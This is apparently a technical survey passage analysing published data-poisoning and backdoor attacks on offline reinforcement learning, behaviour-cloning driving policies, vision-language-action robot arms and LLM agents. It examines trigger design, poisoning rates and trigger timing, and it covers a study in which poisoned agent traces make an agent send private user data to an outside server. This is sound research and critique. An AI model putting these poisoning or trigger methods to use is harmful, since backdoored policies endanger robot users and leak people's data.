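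Zhao and colleagues describe this trigger as statistically in-distribution, meaning that it resembles the data the policy normally sees. The trigger value does fall within the feature's normal range, although its repetition could make the poisoned data detectable, as with BAFFLE. But the state as a whole doesn't resemble normal data, because the method deliberately creates combinations of values that are rare in the clean data and may be physically impossible.

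Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, used the term more strictly, for triggers native to the data on which the agent trains and later acts. They planted such triggers in three environments through multi-task learning, where one agent learns both the ordinary task and the triggered behaviour. This method requires control over training, so their results do not show that a poisoned offline dataset could produce the same backdoor.

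Native triggers have a practical advantage because they can occur without any tampering with sensors. *BLAST* (2025), a paper on attacks against teams of cooperating agents, cites a traffic-control example in which a particular combination of vehicle positions and speeds makes the backdoored controller brake in a way that can cause a crash or a jam. An attacker could presumably create this combination by driving. CS-GBA's trigger is harder to deliver, since a robot whose joints follow the usual correlations will rarely enter the triggered state by itself.

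Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of four environments, *Backdoors in DRL* by Ashcraft and others, to support the claim that algorithms such as CQL penalise triggers far from the normal data. CQL's formula, discussed below, does not support that claim.

### Harmful actions close to recorded ones

BAFFLE takes its harmful actions from a policy trained to minimise return. CS-GBA starts from the recorded action and changes it a little at a time, in the direction that lowers the proxy's Q-value fastest:

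a ← a − η · ∇ₐ Q(s̃, a)

Here s̃ is the state with the trigger in it, ∇ₐ Q is the direction in which the value rises fastest as the action changes, and η is a small step size. After each step, the attacker moves the action back into the permitted range if necessary. A few steps produce an action that is close to the recorded one but has a lower value under the proxy. Staying close limits the harm, because the worst action in a state may be far from the recorded one.

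The attacker then adds a high reward, which Zhao and colleagues define as the maximum reward in the text but as the 75th percentile, as in BAFFLE, in the algorithm listing. If the experiments used the maximum for CS-GBA and the 75th percentile for BAFFLE, some of CS-GBA's advantage would come from the larger reward and not from the three changes.

### What the CQL penalty does to a poisoned record

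Zhao and colleagues argue that the attacker must change actions only slightly. If the attacker pairs the trigger with an action far from the normal data, they write, CQL will push down that action's Q-value even when the recorded reward is high.

The penalty itself suggests otherwise. Kumar and colleagues train the Q-network to minimise the squared Bellman error plus this quantity, averaged over the states in the dataset:

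α · [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over the recorded actions ]

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is a smooth version of a maximum, so it is close to the highest Q-value in the state. The penalty is therefore large when some action has a much higher Q-value than the recorded ones.

In state B, the dataset records swinging the leg, which is worth 4, and the network wrongly estimates the value of an unrecorded kick at 10. With only these two actions, the bracket is log(e⁴ + e¹⁰) − 4, or about 6.0. If the kick's estimated value falls to 5, the bracket shrinks to about 1.3. Training therefore lowers the kick's estimated value, as intended.

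Now suppose that the attacker has added a record of state B with the trigger, in which the robot kicks and gets a reward of 5. The kick is now the recorded action, and the network has to estimate the value of swinging. If its estimate is 4, the bracket is log(e⁴ + e⁵) − 5, or about 0.3. Training can shrink the bracket further by raising the kick's value or lowering the swing's, so the penalty helps the attacker in the triggered state.

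This holds however bad the action is. The penalty lowers an action's value only if the action's share of the exponentials exceeds its share of the records in that state. In a state with a single record, the recorded action's share of the records is 1. Its share of the exponentials cannot exceed that, so the penalty never lowers its value. Kumar and colleagues note that CQL may overestimate recorded actions. They also prove that a strong enough penalty widens the gap between the average value of recorded actions and that of the actions it pushes down. They count this as a benefit, which it is when the records have not been poisoned.

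The penalty also does not measure whether a *state* is unusual. Kumar and colleagues apply it only at states in the dataset, which include the poisoned ones. An unusual trigger should, if anything, make the backdoor easier to learn, because it separates the poisoned states from the clean ones.

Conservatism could still hinder crude poison indirectly, through the way the network generalises rather than by filtering out poisoned records. The triggered state differs from a clean one in only one of 17 numbers, and CQL lowers the estimated value of the kick in the clean state. If the network responds only weakly to the trigger, some of that low value will carry over to the triggered state. An attacker can counter this by making the trigger more distinctive or by choosing an action whose value is less depressed in the clean state. CS-GBA does both.

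### Results at half of BAFFLE's poisoning rate

Zhao and colleagues trained CQL, IQL and BCQ on the D4RL "medium" datasets for Walker2D, Half-Cheetah and Hopper, and ran BAFFLE themselves at 10 per cent for comparison. The returns for CQL were:

| Trigger schedule | Walker2D, BAFFLE | Walker2D, CS-GBA | Half-Cheetah, BAFFLE | Half-Cheetah, CS-GBA | Hopper, BAFFLE | Hopper, CS-GBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
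| No trigger | 3,402 | 3,430 | 4,695 | 4,726 | 951 | 1,941 |
| One step in every 10 | 1,336 | 452 | 2,944 | 2,873 | 29 | 33 |
| One step in every 20 | 3,234 | 3,166 | 3,814 | 3,669 | 286 | 1,377 |
| One step in every 50 | 3,345 | 3,176 | 4,338 | 4,266 | 1,020 | 1,930 |
| 5 steps in a row | 3,258 | 1,973 | 4,640 | 4,642 | 813 | 1,314 |
| 10 steps in a row | 2,655 | 1,769 | 4,632 | 4,534 | 801 | 1,236 |
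| 20 steps in a row | 2,175 | 1,791 | 4,576 | 4,371 | 786 | 1,256 |

On Walker2D with a trigger every 10 steps, CS-GBA reduced the return by 87 per cent, to 452, while BAFFLE reduced it by 61 per cent. With a trigger every 20 steps, CS-GBA reduced it by only 8 per cent. A walker that earns about 3.4 per step would collect 452 in roughly 130 steps, so on average it fell after about 13 triggers. With triggers twice as far apart, it kept going through more than 40. The walker may need between 10 and 20 normal steps to recover its balance, so the effects of triggers 10 steps apart would build up until it fell.

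CS-GBA's trigger bursts on Walker2D did about as much damage as they could. The robot keeps the rewards it earned before the trigger appears, so if a burst starts at a random moment and always makes the walker fall, the average return should still be about half the clean return, or roughly 1,700. The 10-step and 20-step bursts came close to that, and even the 5-step burst left only 1,973. BAFFLE's 5-step burst barely reduced the return. For an attacker who can show the trigger only briefly, this is a larger advantage over BAFFLE than the result with a trigger every 10 steps.

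Returns fell much less on Half-Cheetah. A 20-step burst cut the return by 7.5 per cent for CQL, 4.4 per cent for IQL and 4.0 per cent for BCQ. Under every schedule, CQL lost an average of 17 to 23 points per triggered step, whether the triggers came alone or in a burst. A normal step earns 4.7 points, so each triggered step lost about as much as four or five normal steps earn. The robot evidently stumbled and recovered, without the collapse seen on Walker2D. Frequent triggers still caused large losses, and one every 10 steps cut IQL's return from 4,672 to 2,395, compared with 3,367 under BAFFLE.

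The other two algorithms, BCQ and IQL, gave mixed results elsewhere. On Walker2D with a 20-step burst, BCQ's return was 1,169 under CS-GBA and 2,015 under BAFFLE, but IQL's was nearly the same under both (829 under CS-GBA and 825 under BAFFLE). On Hopper, the 20-step burst did slightly more damage to BCQ under BAFFLE than under CS-GBA.

Zhao and colleagues report no random seeds, error bars or number of test episodes. Their tables give a rough idea of the noise, since showing the trigger sometimes raised the return. For BCQ poisoned with BAFFLE on Walker2D, the return rose from 2,052 to 2,287 with a 5-step burst. A trigger meant to make the policy fail should not add 235 points, so gaps of one or two hundred points are weak evidence that one attack is stronger. The gap between 452 and 1,336 is much larger, but Zhao and colleagues do not show how much it would change if they retrained the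 policies.

They also did not show the new trigger to unpoisoned policies, which a break in the usual relation between sensor readings might well confuse.

### Which changes mattered

To separate the three changes, Zhao and colleagues replaced each with a simpler version. They also tried records ranked just below the top 5 per cent, and a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. The table gives CQL's return without the trigger and then with a trigger every 10 steps:

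| Version of the attack | Walker2D | Half-Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CS-GBA | 3,430 → 452 | 4,726 → 2,873 | 1,941 → 33 |
| Random records | 3,485 → 2,972 | 4,796 → 3,310 | 1,989 → 1,031 |
| Median trigger | 3,195 → 2,741 | 4,702 → 3,304 | 978 → 32 |
| Actions from a return-minimising policy | 3,284 → 994 | 4,712 → 2,281 | 997 → 33 |
| Records ranked in the top 5–10% | 3,087 → 1,580 | 4,712 → 3,345 | 1,820 → 47 |
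| Top 10% of records | 2,382 → 213 | 4,696 → 3,106 | 937 → 34 |

Selection by TD error has the best support. Poisoning random records did less damage on all three robots. On Walker2D, the return was lowest when the top-ranked records were poisoned, higher with the next group and highest with random records. The random version also partly substitutes for the missing test on clean policies, because it uses the same trigger. It reduced the return on Walker2D by only 15 per cent, which suggests that the trigger alone accounts for little of the 87 per cent loss. On Hopper it reduced the return by almost half, so the disturbance from the trigger could matter more there.

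However, the advantage depends on the schedule. With a 20-step burst on Walker2D, the return was 1,803 with random records and 1,791 with chosen ones. Both are close to the limit for a burst at a random moment, so this schedule could not have shown a difference.

The new trigger also helped on Walker2D, where the return had stayed at 2,741 with the median trigger. Zhao and colleagues explain that the network recognises a rare value more easily than a common one. This explanation seems right, but it fits badly with their argument that triggers must blend in to get past CQL.

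The case for CS-GBA's new actions is weaker. Actions from a return-minimising policy still cut the Walker2D return from 3,284 to 994, so CQL did not filter them out. These actions did more damage than CS-GBA's on Half-Cheetah, and also on Walker2D with a trigger every 20 steps, where they lowered the return by 482 points and CS-GBA's lowered it by 264. CS-GBA's actions did more damage in short bursts on Walker2D, but the results do not show that an attacker needs them to poison CQL.

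### The collapse on Hopper

On Hopper, BAFFLE cut CQL's clean return to 951, compared with about 2,000 for an unpoisoned policy. A developer would probably notice that, so BAFFLE's low triggered return of 29 should not count as a successful backdoor. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop in clean return to "aggressive random poisoning". Random selection alone cannot be the cause, because their own random version, at a 5 per cent poisoning rate, kept a clean return of 1,989.

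Three other versions also collapsed, scoring 978 with the median trigger, 997 with the return-minimising actions and 937 with the 10 per cent rate. Zhao and colleagues explain each failure separately. For example, they say median readings are so common that the policy mistakes normal states for triggered ones. But all four failures scored within 60 points of one another, and the successes all scored between 1,820 and 1,989. CQL may have two typical outcomes on this dataset, a good gait and a poor one, with chance partly determining which one a training run produces. Repeating each run with several seeds would show whether this is the case.

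The higher poisoning rate also cut the clean return on Walker2D to 2,382. BAFFLE altered the same number of records, chosen at random, and had a clean return of 3,402. High-error records therefore seem to matter for ordinary walking too, and overwriting too many of them reveals the attack, so CS-GBA's smaller budget is partly a necessity.

Attackers who don't want a backdoor can also use this effect. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) describes an attack with no trigger, meant only to ruin the trained policy. It fixes the sum of the squared changes across the dataset and shows that, under its assumptions, the best allocation makes each record's change proportional to its TD error. On Walker2D this cut CQL's average return over five seeds from 3,718 to 681, compared with 929 when every targeted record had the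 same limit. The paper claims that the changes evade detection but presents no test of this. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on rare sequences of behaviour instead. The attack groups similar state-action pairs, finds the sequences of groups that occur least often, and slightly alters those records until the sequences disappear from the data. A dataset of mostly straight driving, for example, might lose its few turns. The paper reports that altering 1 per cent of the data cut performance by 90 per cent. An ordinary test could expose either attack, but both show how much can depend on a small part of a dataset.

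Qiu and colleagues also provide a baseline that the CS-GBA report lacks, and three of the report's four authors worked on that earlier paper. Its unpoisoned Walker2D policies earned 3,718 with CQL, 2,984 with BCQ and 1,779 with IQL, compared with clean returns of 3,430, 2,035 and 1,429 under CS-GBA. If the two sets of experiments used the same data and settings, the poison reduced returns by 8 per cent for CQL, 32 per cent for BCQ and 20 per cent for IQL. BAFFLE's clean returns for BCQ and IQL were similar or lower, so CS-GBA is no easier to notice than BAFFLE here, but both attacks would be easier to notice than a comparison between them suggests.

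### Two measurements of BAFFLE

The comparison also depends on whether Zhao and colleagues reproduced BAFFLE faithfully. The table sets the returns that Gong and colleagues published for CQL beside those from the rerun, both at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent:

| Trigger schedule | Half-Cheetah, original | Half-Cheetah, rerun | Walker2D, original | Walker2D, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 4,700 | 4,695 | 3,507 | 3,402 |
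| One step in every 10 | 3,048 | 2,944 | 2,297 | 1,336 |
| One step in every 20 | 4,016 | 3,814 | 2,953 | 3,234 |
| One step in every 50 | 4,348 | 4,338 | 3,651 | 3,345 |
| 5 steps in a row | 4,429 | 4,640 | 3,516 | 3,258 |
| 10 steps in a row | 2,785 | 4,632 | 2,852 | 2,655 |
| 20 steps in a row | 1,710 | 4,576 | 1,656 | 2,175 |

On Half-Cheetah, the original and rerun results are close without the trigger and when it appears for single steps, but they differ greatly for long bursts. A 20-step burst lowered the return by 2,990 points in the original and 119 in the rerun. One unusual training run is unlikely to explain this, because IQL and BCQ show the same pattern. With the 20-step trigger, IQL's return was 1,586 in the original and 4,527 in the rerun, and BCQ's was 2,025 and 4,484.

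In the original, the robot did not recover from a long burst, while in the rerun it recovered almost at once. A difference in the harmful actions could explain this, though no experiment has tested the idea. Gong and colleagues used the worst of several return-minimising policies, while Zhao and colleagues write only that their version used "inverted-loss action generation". A less thoroughly trained bad policy might output single actions that are just as disruptive, but not the coordinated sequence needed to tip the robot over. That would weaken the bursts and leave the single-step results unchanged, which is the pattern in the table.

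The timing of the burst may differ too. In the original, behaviour cloning's return on Hopper fell from 3,544 to 699 with a 20-step burst. If bursts had started at random points in the 1,000-step episode, the robot would have earned about half its usual return before the trigger appeared. A return of 699 implies that bursts typically began in the first fifth of the episode. An early start leaves more reward to lose, but it could only about double the damage compared with a random start, and a robot that recovers quickly loses little whenever the burst begins.

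The two experiments may also differ in other ways. Gong and colleagues used the d3rlpy library, while Zhao and colleagues don't name their implementation. D4RL has issued its datasets in several versions, and the two teams may have used different ones for Half-Cheetah and Walker2D. For Hopper, the original used "medium-expert" data and the rerun used "medium", so those results are not comparable. The teams may also have chosen different sets of three velocities, and their software may store states differently. If a file holds each state only once, writing a trigger into it also changes the next state of the preceding record, which lets the poison spread directly backwards through the Bellman update.

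In the weaker rerun mentioned in the previous section, Wang and colleagues also found small effects from bursts, though with a different trigger. BAFFLE's effect on Half-Cheetah therefore seems to depend on details that the published description leaves unclear.

Whether CS-GBA appears stronger than BAFFLE can depend on which measurement of BAFFLE is used. With a trigger every 10 steps on Walker2D, CS-GBA lowers the return to 452, far below both BAFFLE measurements. With a 20-step burst on Half-Cheetah, it lowers the return to 4,371, slightly below the 4,576 from the rerun of BAFFLE. The original BAFFLE attack, however, lowered the same algorithm's return to 1,710.

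## Poisoned demonstrations for policies that copy recorded actions

BAFFLE and CS-GBA both write false rewards into the records they alter. Behaviour cloning ignores rewards, so an attacker who expects the victim to use it can leave the rewards unchanged. The attacker only needs to pair the trigger with the same action every time it appears in the data.

In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) also left the recorded actions unchanged. Their attacker wants a car to accelerate on command, and so adds a small red square to some of the frames in which the driver was already accelerating. Every altered record still shows a sensible action for the road in the picture. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because the recorded action (the "label" in supervised learning) stays the same.

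### How an honest action can carry a backdoor

Behaviour cloning trains the network to give the recorded action a high probability. If the network gives that action probability p, the loss for the record is −log p, and the update raises the action's score in proportion to 1 − p. A record whose action the network already predicts well therefore changes the network very little.

Kalra and colleagues added a square to 5 per cent of the frames labelled "gas". These marked frames made up 2.31 per cent of the whole dataset, so about 46 per cent of all frames must have carried that label. A network can reduce its loss by learning that the square means gas, but only slightly if it can already predict gas from the road. If it gives gas a probability of 0.99 on a marked frame, the error that drives learning is only 0.01. If it gives gas a probability of 0.6, the error is 0.4, or 40 times as large.

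That push affects both the weights that respond to the road and those that respond to the square. Other frames show a similar road where the driver did something else, and training on them pushes the road weights back. The square weights aren't pushed back, because the square never appears with another action. Eventually the square may be enough to make the policy press the gas on a sharp bend, even though no record showed the square on one.

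Attackers in other fields have found clean-label poisoning harder. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024), a paper on systems that interpret speech, states that the trigger works only with an adversarial perturbation, a calculated distortion of the input. The distortion makes the original content harder to recognise, so the network has to rely on the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, describes an early clean-label attack on image classifiers that succeeded only about 60 per cent of the time against a network trained from scratch, even though the attacker knew everything about the victim's model.

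Kalra and colleagues used a plain patch with no distortion. It may have worked because driving is more ambiguous than naming the object in a photograph. On a straight road, accelerating, coasting and slightly correcting the steering can all be reasonable, and a driver may choose differently in two nearly identical frames. The road then doesn't fully predict the action, so the policy can predict it better by also using the patch. If this inference is right, the attack would work less well on data where the scene determines the action.

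A clean-label attacker can also do fewer kinds of harm, because they can only force actions that the demonstrator took. For example, they could not teach a walking robot to kick itself over if no demonstration included that kick. They have to find an ordinary action and trigger it in a situation where it does damage.

### Control of the accelerator in Car Racing

Car Racing is a simple driving game seen from above. The policy receives a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels and picks one of five actions: gas, brake, left, right or nothing. Kalra and colleagues trained an agent online for a million steps, recorded its driving as the expert demonstrations, and trained a small image network to copy them. The red patch covered 3 by 3 pixels in the top-left corner, or 9 of the image's 9,216.

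They varied the share of gas frames with the patch from 0 to 100 per cent and trained five policies at each setting. At 5 per cent, the attack success rate (here the share of triggered frames on which the policy chose gas) was already nearly 100 per cent, and it stayed there at higher settings. Ordinary driving scores hardly changed until more than 70 or 80 per cent of gas frames had the patch, and at 100 per cent the policy could no longer drive.

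Kalra and colleagues attribute this collapse to unstable training. A simpler explanation is that the policy had too few clean examples of acceleration to learn from. When 80 per cent of the gas frames have the patch, gas accounts for only about 15 per cent of the unmarked frames, compared with 46 per cent of frames in the original data. When all the gas frames have it, every example of acceleration includes a red square in the corner, so the policy has not been trained to accelerate without one, as a normal test requires.

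They also compared the red patch with a square of random grey-toned noise. They generated the noise once and reused it, because noise that changed from frame to frame would be much harder to learn. With 5 per cent of gas frames poisoned, the averages over ten training runs were:

| Patch in the training data | Mean reward without the trigger | Share of triggered frames answered with gas |
|---|---|---|
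| None | 841.28 | 30.80% |
| Red | 838.99 | 96.45% |
| Noise | 836.56 | 80.35% |

The clean scores differ by less than 1 per cent, so a developer could not pick out the poisoned policies by their driving. The unpoisoned policy in the top row chose gas in only 30.80 per cent of the test frames. It would have done so nearly every time if gas had always been the right action, so the poisoned policies must have accelerated in many frames that called for something else.

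The noise patch needed more poison to match the red one. It reached near-perfect control when it appeared in 20 to 25 per cent of the gas frames, or about 9 to 12 per cent of the dataset. A third trigger, which slightly brightens a small region and could pass for a change in lighting, reached 88.13 per cent control at the lower rate in a separate set of runs. Size mattered less than visibility, and control stopped improving once the red patch was about 5 by 5 pixels.

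Gong and colleagues suggested that BAFFLE's driving policies lost less return than its robot policies because a patch covering under 1 per cent of the image is hard to learn. Kalra and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this explanation, since their patch covers about a tenth of 1 per cent and their policies learned it almost perfectly. The tasks and networks differ, but BAFFLE's driving policies may also have learned the trigger well and then recovered from the bad actions. Distinguishing between these cases requires an attack success rate, not just the return.

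### Choosing the moment to trigger

Full control of the accelerator is useless on a straight road, where the car should be accelerating anyway. Kalra and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a budget of 100 triggered steps per episode and compared two ways of spending it. One picks steps at random. The other uses the *entropy* of the policy's output, a measure of how undecided it is:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

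The sum runs over the five actions. Entropy is 0 when the policy is certain of one action and about 1.61 when it gives all five the same probability. The attacker shows the trigger when entropy is below 0.005 and the policy is about to choose something other than gas. Three invented frames illustrate the rule:

| Frame | Gas | Nothing | Left | Right | Brake | Entropy | Show the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
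| Gentle straight | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.97 | No, several actions would do |
| Standing start | 0.9996 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.004 | No, the policy will choose gas anyway |
| Sharp left bend | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.004 | Yes |

The threshold is strict, since the policy has to give one action a probability of more than 99.9 per cent. Such certainty suggests that only one action is right, so forcing a different one is likely to send the car off the road and into situations that the expert never recorded. (The paper's conclusion describes the chosen moments as states of high uncertainty, which is the opposite of the rule that the experiments used.)

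The mean rewards over 100 episodes, with standard errors in brackets, were:

| Trigger | No attack | 100 random steps | 100 chosen steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red patch | 832.74 (12.84) | 794.96 (15.12) | −4,731.69 (1,178.56) |
| Noise patch | 858.38 (9.31) | 841.96 (8.30) | 577.43 (16.46) |

Random triggers reduced the red-patch policy's reward by less than 5 per cent, even though the patch controls the accelerator almost completely. Chosen triggers did far more damage, but the score of −4,731.69 is strange because a score can hardly fall below −200 over the usual 1,000 frames. The game's standard rules deduct 0.1 points per frame and 100 points for leaving the playing field, which ends the episode. The most likely explanation is that the test kept running and deducting points after the car had left the field.

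The standard error over 100 episodes implies a standard deviation of nearly 11,800, which also suggests that a few episodes were extreme. If 17 episodes scored about −31,000 and the rest about 600, the mean and standard deviation would both be close to the published figures. The attack may therefore have caused extremely low scores in about one episode in six and moderate harm in the others, though only the individual scores could confirm this. The noise patch, which reduced the policy's reward by about a third, is a better guide to the effect of timing than the red patch's average.

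Low entropy may not account for all of that effect. Random timing wastes many triggers on frames where the policy would have accelerated anyway, and the entropy rule skips those frames. The rule also uses up its allotted triggers on the first frames that qualify, and several of those may come from the same bend. BAFFLE's triggers did more harm when they appeared in a row than when they were scattered, and the same may be true here. A fairer comparison would show the trigger in equally long bursts, at random moments when the policy was not about to accelerate.

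To follow the rule, the attacker must read the policy's action probabilities at every frame and alter the image before the policy acts on it. Few attackers would have that much access to a moving car. A cruder version of the attack might not require this access, since anyone can see where the sharp bends are and put a sign there. Kalra and colleagues mention physical objects as possible triggers but did not test any.

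The study covers one simulated game with five separate actions, and a program supplied the demonstrations. Most robots output continuous numbers, so a policy copies them by matching values instead of picking from a list, and the trigger might shift the action only part of the way toward the attacker's chosen action. Human drivers are also less consistent than a trained agent. By the argument above, their inconsistency could make the backdoor easier to plant, but it would leave fewer moments of near certainty for the entropy rule to find.

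### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the blue cup on the plate". Developers usually take a large model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it on demonstrations of their own task. They typically use behaviour cloning, often with only a few hundred demonstrations, so a handful of poisoned ones can make up a noticeable share of the data.

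Several groups have poisoned such demonstrations without touching the model. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DropVLA*, made a robot arm open its gripper and drop what it was holding. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, redirected the arm to a different task, an attack they call GoBA. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, did the same with an attack named BackdoorVLA. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, made a cheap desktop arm move to a fixed position and ignore its task. All four attacks rewrite the recorded actions, so they are not clean-label. The poisoning rates count whole demonstrations, meaning trajectories:

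| Study | Poisoning rate | Trigger | Result with the trigger | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 0.31% | Red patch in the camera image | Gripper opened in 98.67–99.83% of simulated trials | Yes, a Franka arm |
| Zhou and colleagues | 10% | A box with a toxic-material label | Attacker's task completed in 97.0% of simulated trials with the π0 model, 58.4% with OpenVLA | No |
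| Li and colleagues | 4% | An object and the word "magic" between asterisks | Attacker's task completed in 58.4% of simulated trials, averaged over three models | Yes, a Franka arm: 50% |
| Bühler and Schutera | 0.93% (3 of 323) | The word "!Imperio" in the instruction | Normal task completed in 0% of trials | Yes, an SO-101 arm: all trials |

A backdoor that triggers a single movement needs much less poisoned data than one that triggers a whole task. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA, an openly available model, on 432 simulated demonstrations and poisoned 0.31 per cent of them. That works out to 1.3 demonstrations, so they presumably altered one or two. In each, they picked a moment when the gripper was holding an object, added the patch from then on, and changed the gripper command from "closed" to "open" for eight steps in a row. The model learns from overlapping eight-step windows,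 so changing only one step could give it contradictory training examples for the same moment. They counted an attack as successful only if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds of the patch appearing. Without the patch, the poisoned model kept at least 98.5 per cent of the clean model's task success rate.

Moderate changes to the patch's appearance made little difference, but moving it to a part of the image that the poisoned demonstrations had not covered sharply reduced the attack's success. This bears on the question BAFFLE's driving test left open. A policy that learned the trigger in one corner may well ignore it elsewhere, so an attacker who plans to use a real object would have to include it in many positions in the data.

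Redirecting a whole task is harder because the robot has to approach, grasp, carry and place an object, and an error at any stage spoils the attempt. Zhou and colleagues had people record the extra demonstrations, in which the arm ignored the instruction, picked up the labelled box and put it on the right side of the table. With OpenVLA, the arm touched the box but failed to move it to the right side in about 33 to 41 per cent of triggered trials, depending on the set of tasks. If those attempts count, the trigger changed the robot's goal in more than nine trials out of ten, and the lower success rate mostly reflects errors in execution. Performance without the box did not suffer. This attack needs no separate test on a clean policy, because a clean policy would not be expected to carry the box to that spot.

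The poisoning rate matters more for these attacks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, reran GoBA and BackdoorVLA at 1 per cent on four models, and the average success rates fell to between 8 and 18 per cent. Their own attack did much better at that rate, but it requires control of the training, not just poisoned data. The rerun may underrate the older attacks, because its models may have trained less well in general. One of the models poisoned with GoBA completed 81.5 per cent of its normal tasks, compared with a published 97.1 per cent for the clean model, whereas Zhou and colleagues had seen no such loss with ten times as much poison. Huang and colleagues warn, however, that the published clean figures may come from different test procedures.

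### Tests on physical arms

Success rates drop outside the simulator. Li and colleagues tested the attack on a Franka arm whose normal task was to put a blue cup on a plate. When the trigger, a blue cube plus the code word, was present, the arm was supposed to move a piece of fried chicken instead, into a bin in one version and onto the plate in another. It did so in 50 per cent of trials, and it completed its normal task in 60 per cent of trials without the trigger. The results include no unpoisoned model for comparison, so they don't show whether the poison lowered the normal task's success rate.

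Li and colleagues also tried an earlier version of the gripper attack, then called TabVLA, on the same arm. It succeeded in 20 per cent of trials, compared with over 90 per cent in simulation with the same type of model. The trigger's position could be one reason, since a cube on a real table does not stay in a fixed corner of the image. Xu and colleagues claim "non-trivial attack efficacy" for the later version on a Franka arm with a camera that moves relative to the trigger. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while a robot is running, demonstrates GoBA on a real arm. The arm was told to put a carrot in a pot, but it picked up a knife when an eggplant lay on the table.

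Bühler and Schutera ran the most complete test on hardware. They recorded 400 clean demonstrations of an arm placing a Lego brick on a black square and kept 80 of them for testing. They added three poisoned demonstrations, made from existing recordings, to the other 320. Each poisoned demonstration had the trigger word before the instruction, repeated the first camera image throughout, and used the same fixed joint position for every action. The model trained on this mixture placed the brick in about half of the trials without the trigger word and in none of the 90 trials with it.

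The trigger word alone accounts for part of that drop. A model trained only on clean data succeeded in about 50 per cent of trials without the word and 27.8 per cent with it. The poison must explain the rest, because a model that succeeds about a quarter of the time would almost never fail 90 trials in a row. With one poisoned demonstration instead of three, the success rate was 6.7 per cent, but the predicted movements stayed close to normal. That model had become unreliable when the instruction contained the word, but it had not yet learned the attacker's fixed position.

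It is unknown whether three demonstrations would be enough in a larger dataset. Bühler and Schutera point to a collection of about 22,900 demonstrations contributed by users of LeRobot, an open-source robotics library. An attacker would have to supply about 230 of them if the attack needs a fixed share of the dataset, but a single small upload could be enough if it needs a fixed number.

The triggers in these studies are easier to deliver than BAFFLE's frozen joint velocities. For example, anyone in the room can put a box on a table. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the arm's starting position instead, so the attacker need not add anything visible to the scene. A code word is a less convincing threat, because someone who can edit the robot's instruction could often just write a different instruction. It would matter more if the attacker could hide the word in text that a user copies, or if the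 robot refused openly harmful instructions.

### Recorded traces of language-model agents

Developers also train language models to copy recorded sequences of tool calls and web actions. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned such traces so that the fine-tuned agent would send private user data to an outside server when it saw the trigger. In a simulated shop, adding 100 poisoned samples to 4,000 clean ones (2.5 per cent) made a seven-billion-parameter model leak data in 97.13 per cent of triggered tasks. With 80 samples the rate was 1.02 per cent, and with 40 it was zero. On web tasks with 45,000 clean samples, 454 poisoned ones (1 per cent) gave a rate of 99.1 per cent, but the attack needed at least 225 to have any effect. The larger dataset thus required more poisoned samples but a smaller percentage. Each web sample is one observation and one action rather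 than a full trajectory, so the percentages are not directly comparable with those for the robots. The poisoned agents completed as many ordinary tasks as clean ones. Boisvert and colleagues then trained a poisoned shop agent further with online reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. Its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4 to 45.3 per cent, while the leak rate stayed above 99 per cent. The trigger never appeared during this extra training, and the reward depended only on completing the task, so the agent never lost reward for leaking data.

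## The TrojanTO study of Decision Transformers

Behaviour cloning copies good and bad recorded actions alike. A Decision Transformer also copies recorded actions, but it takes into account how much reward followed them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, built it from a small version of the network used in GPT language models. It learns to predict the next action in a recorded trajectory much as a language model predicts the next word, and it needs no Q-values or Bellman updates.

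### Asking for a return

For each recorded step, the network reads the state, the action and the *return-to-go*, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

A Decision Transformer takes only the most recent steps as input, often 20. Training minimises the squared difference between its predicted action and the recorded one. States and returns-to-go are only inputs, so the network does not have to predict them.

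Future rewards are unknown when the policy runs, so the user supplies a target return, such as an expert's. After every step, the program subtracts the reward just earned and feeds in the remainder as the next return-to-go. A high target leads the model to imitate behaviour that preceded high returns in the data. On D4RL's walking and running datasets, where 100 is an expert's score, Chen and colleagues reported an average of 74.7 for the Decision Transformer, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for behaviour cloning.

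Suppose a walker's trajectory has four steps, and an attacker changes the third reward from 2 to 10:

| Step | Recorded action | Reward | Return-to-go | Reward after the edit | Return-to-go after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Push | 3 | 14 | 3 | 22 |
| 2 | Swing | 4 | 11 | 4 | 19 |
| 3 | Push | 2 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 | Swing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The edit raises the return-to-go by 8 at steps 1, 2 and 3, but doesn't change it at step 4 or change any of the actions. The network now learns to push at step 3 when the user still wants 15 points, instead of 7. Editing rewards will not teach it to kick if no record shows a kick.

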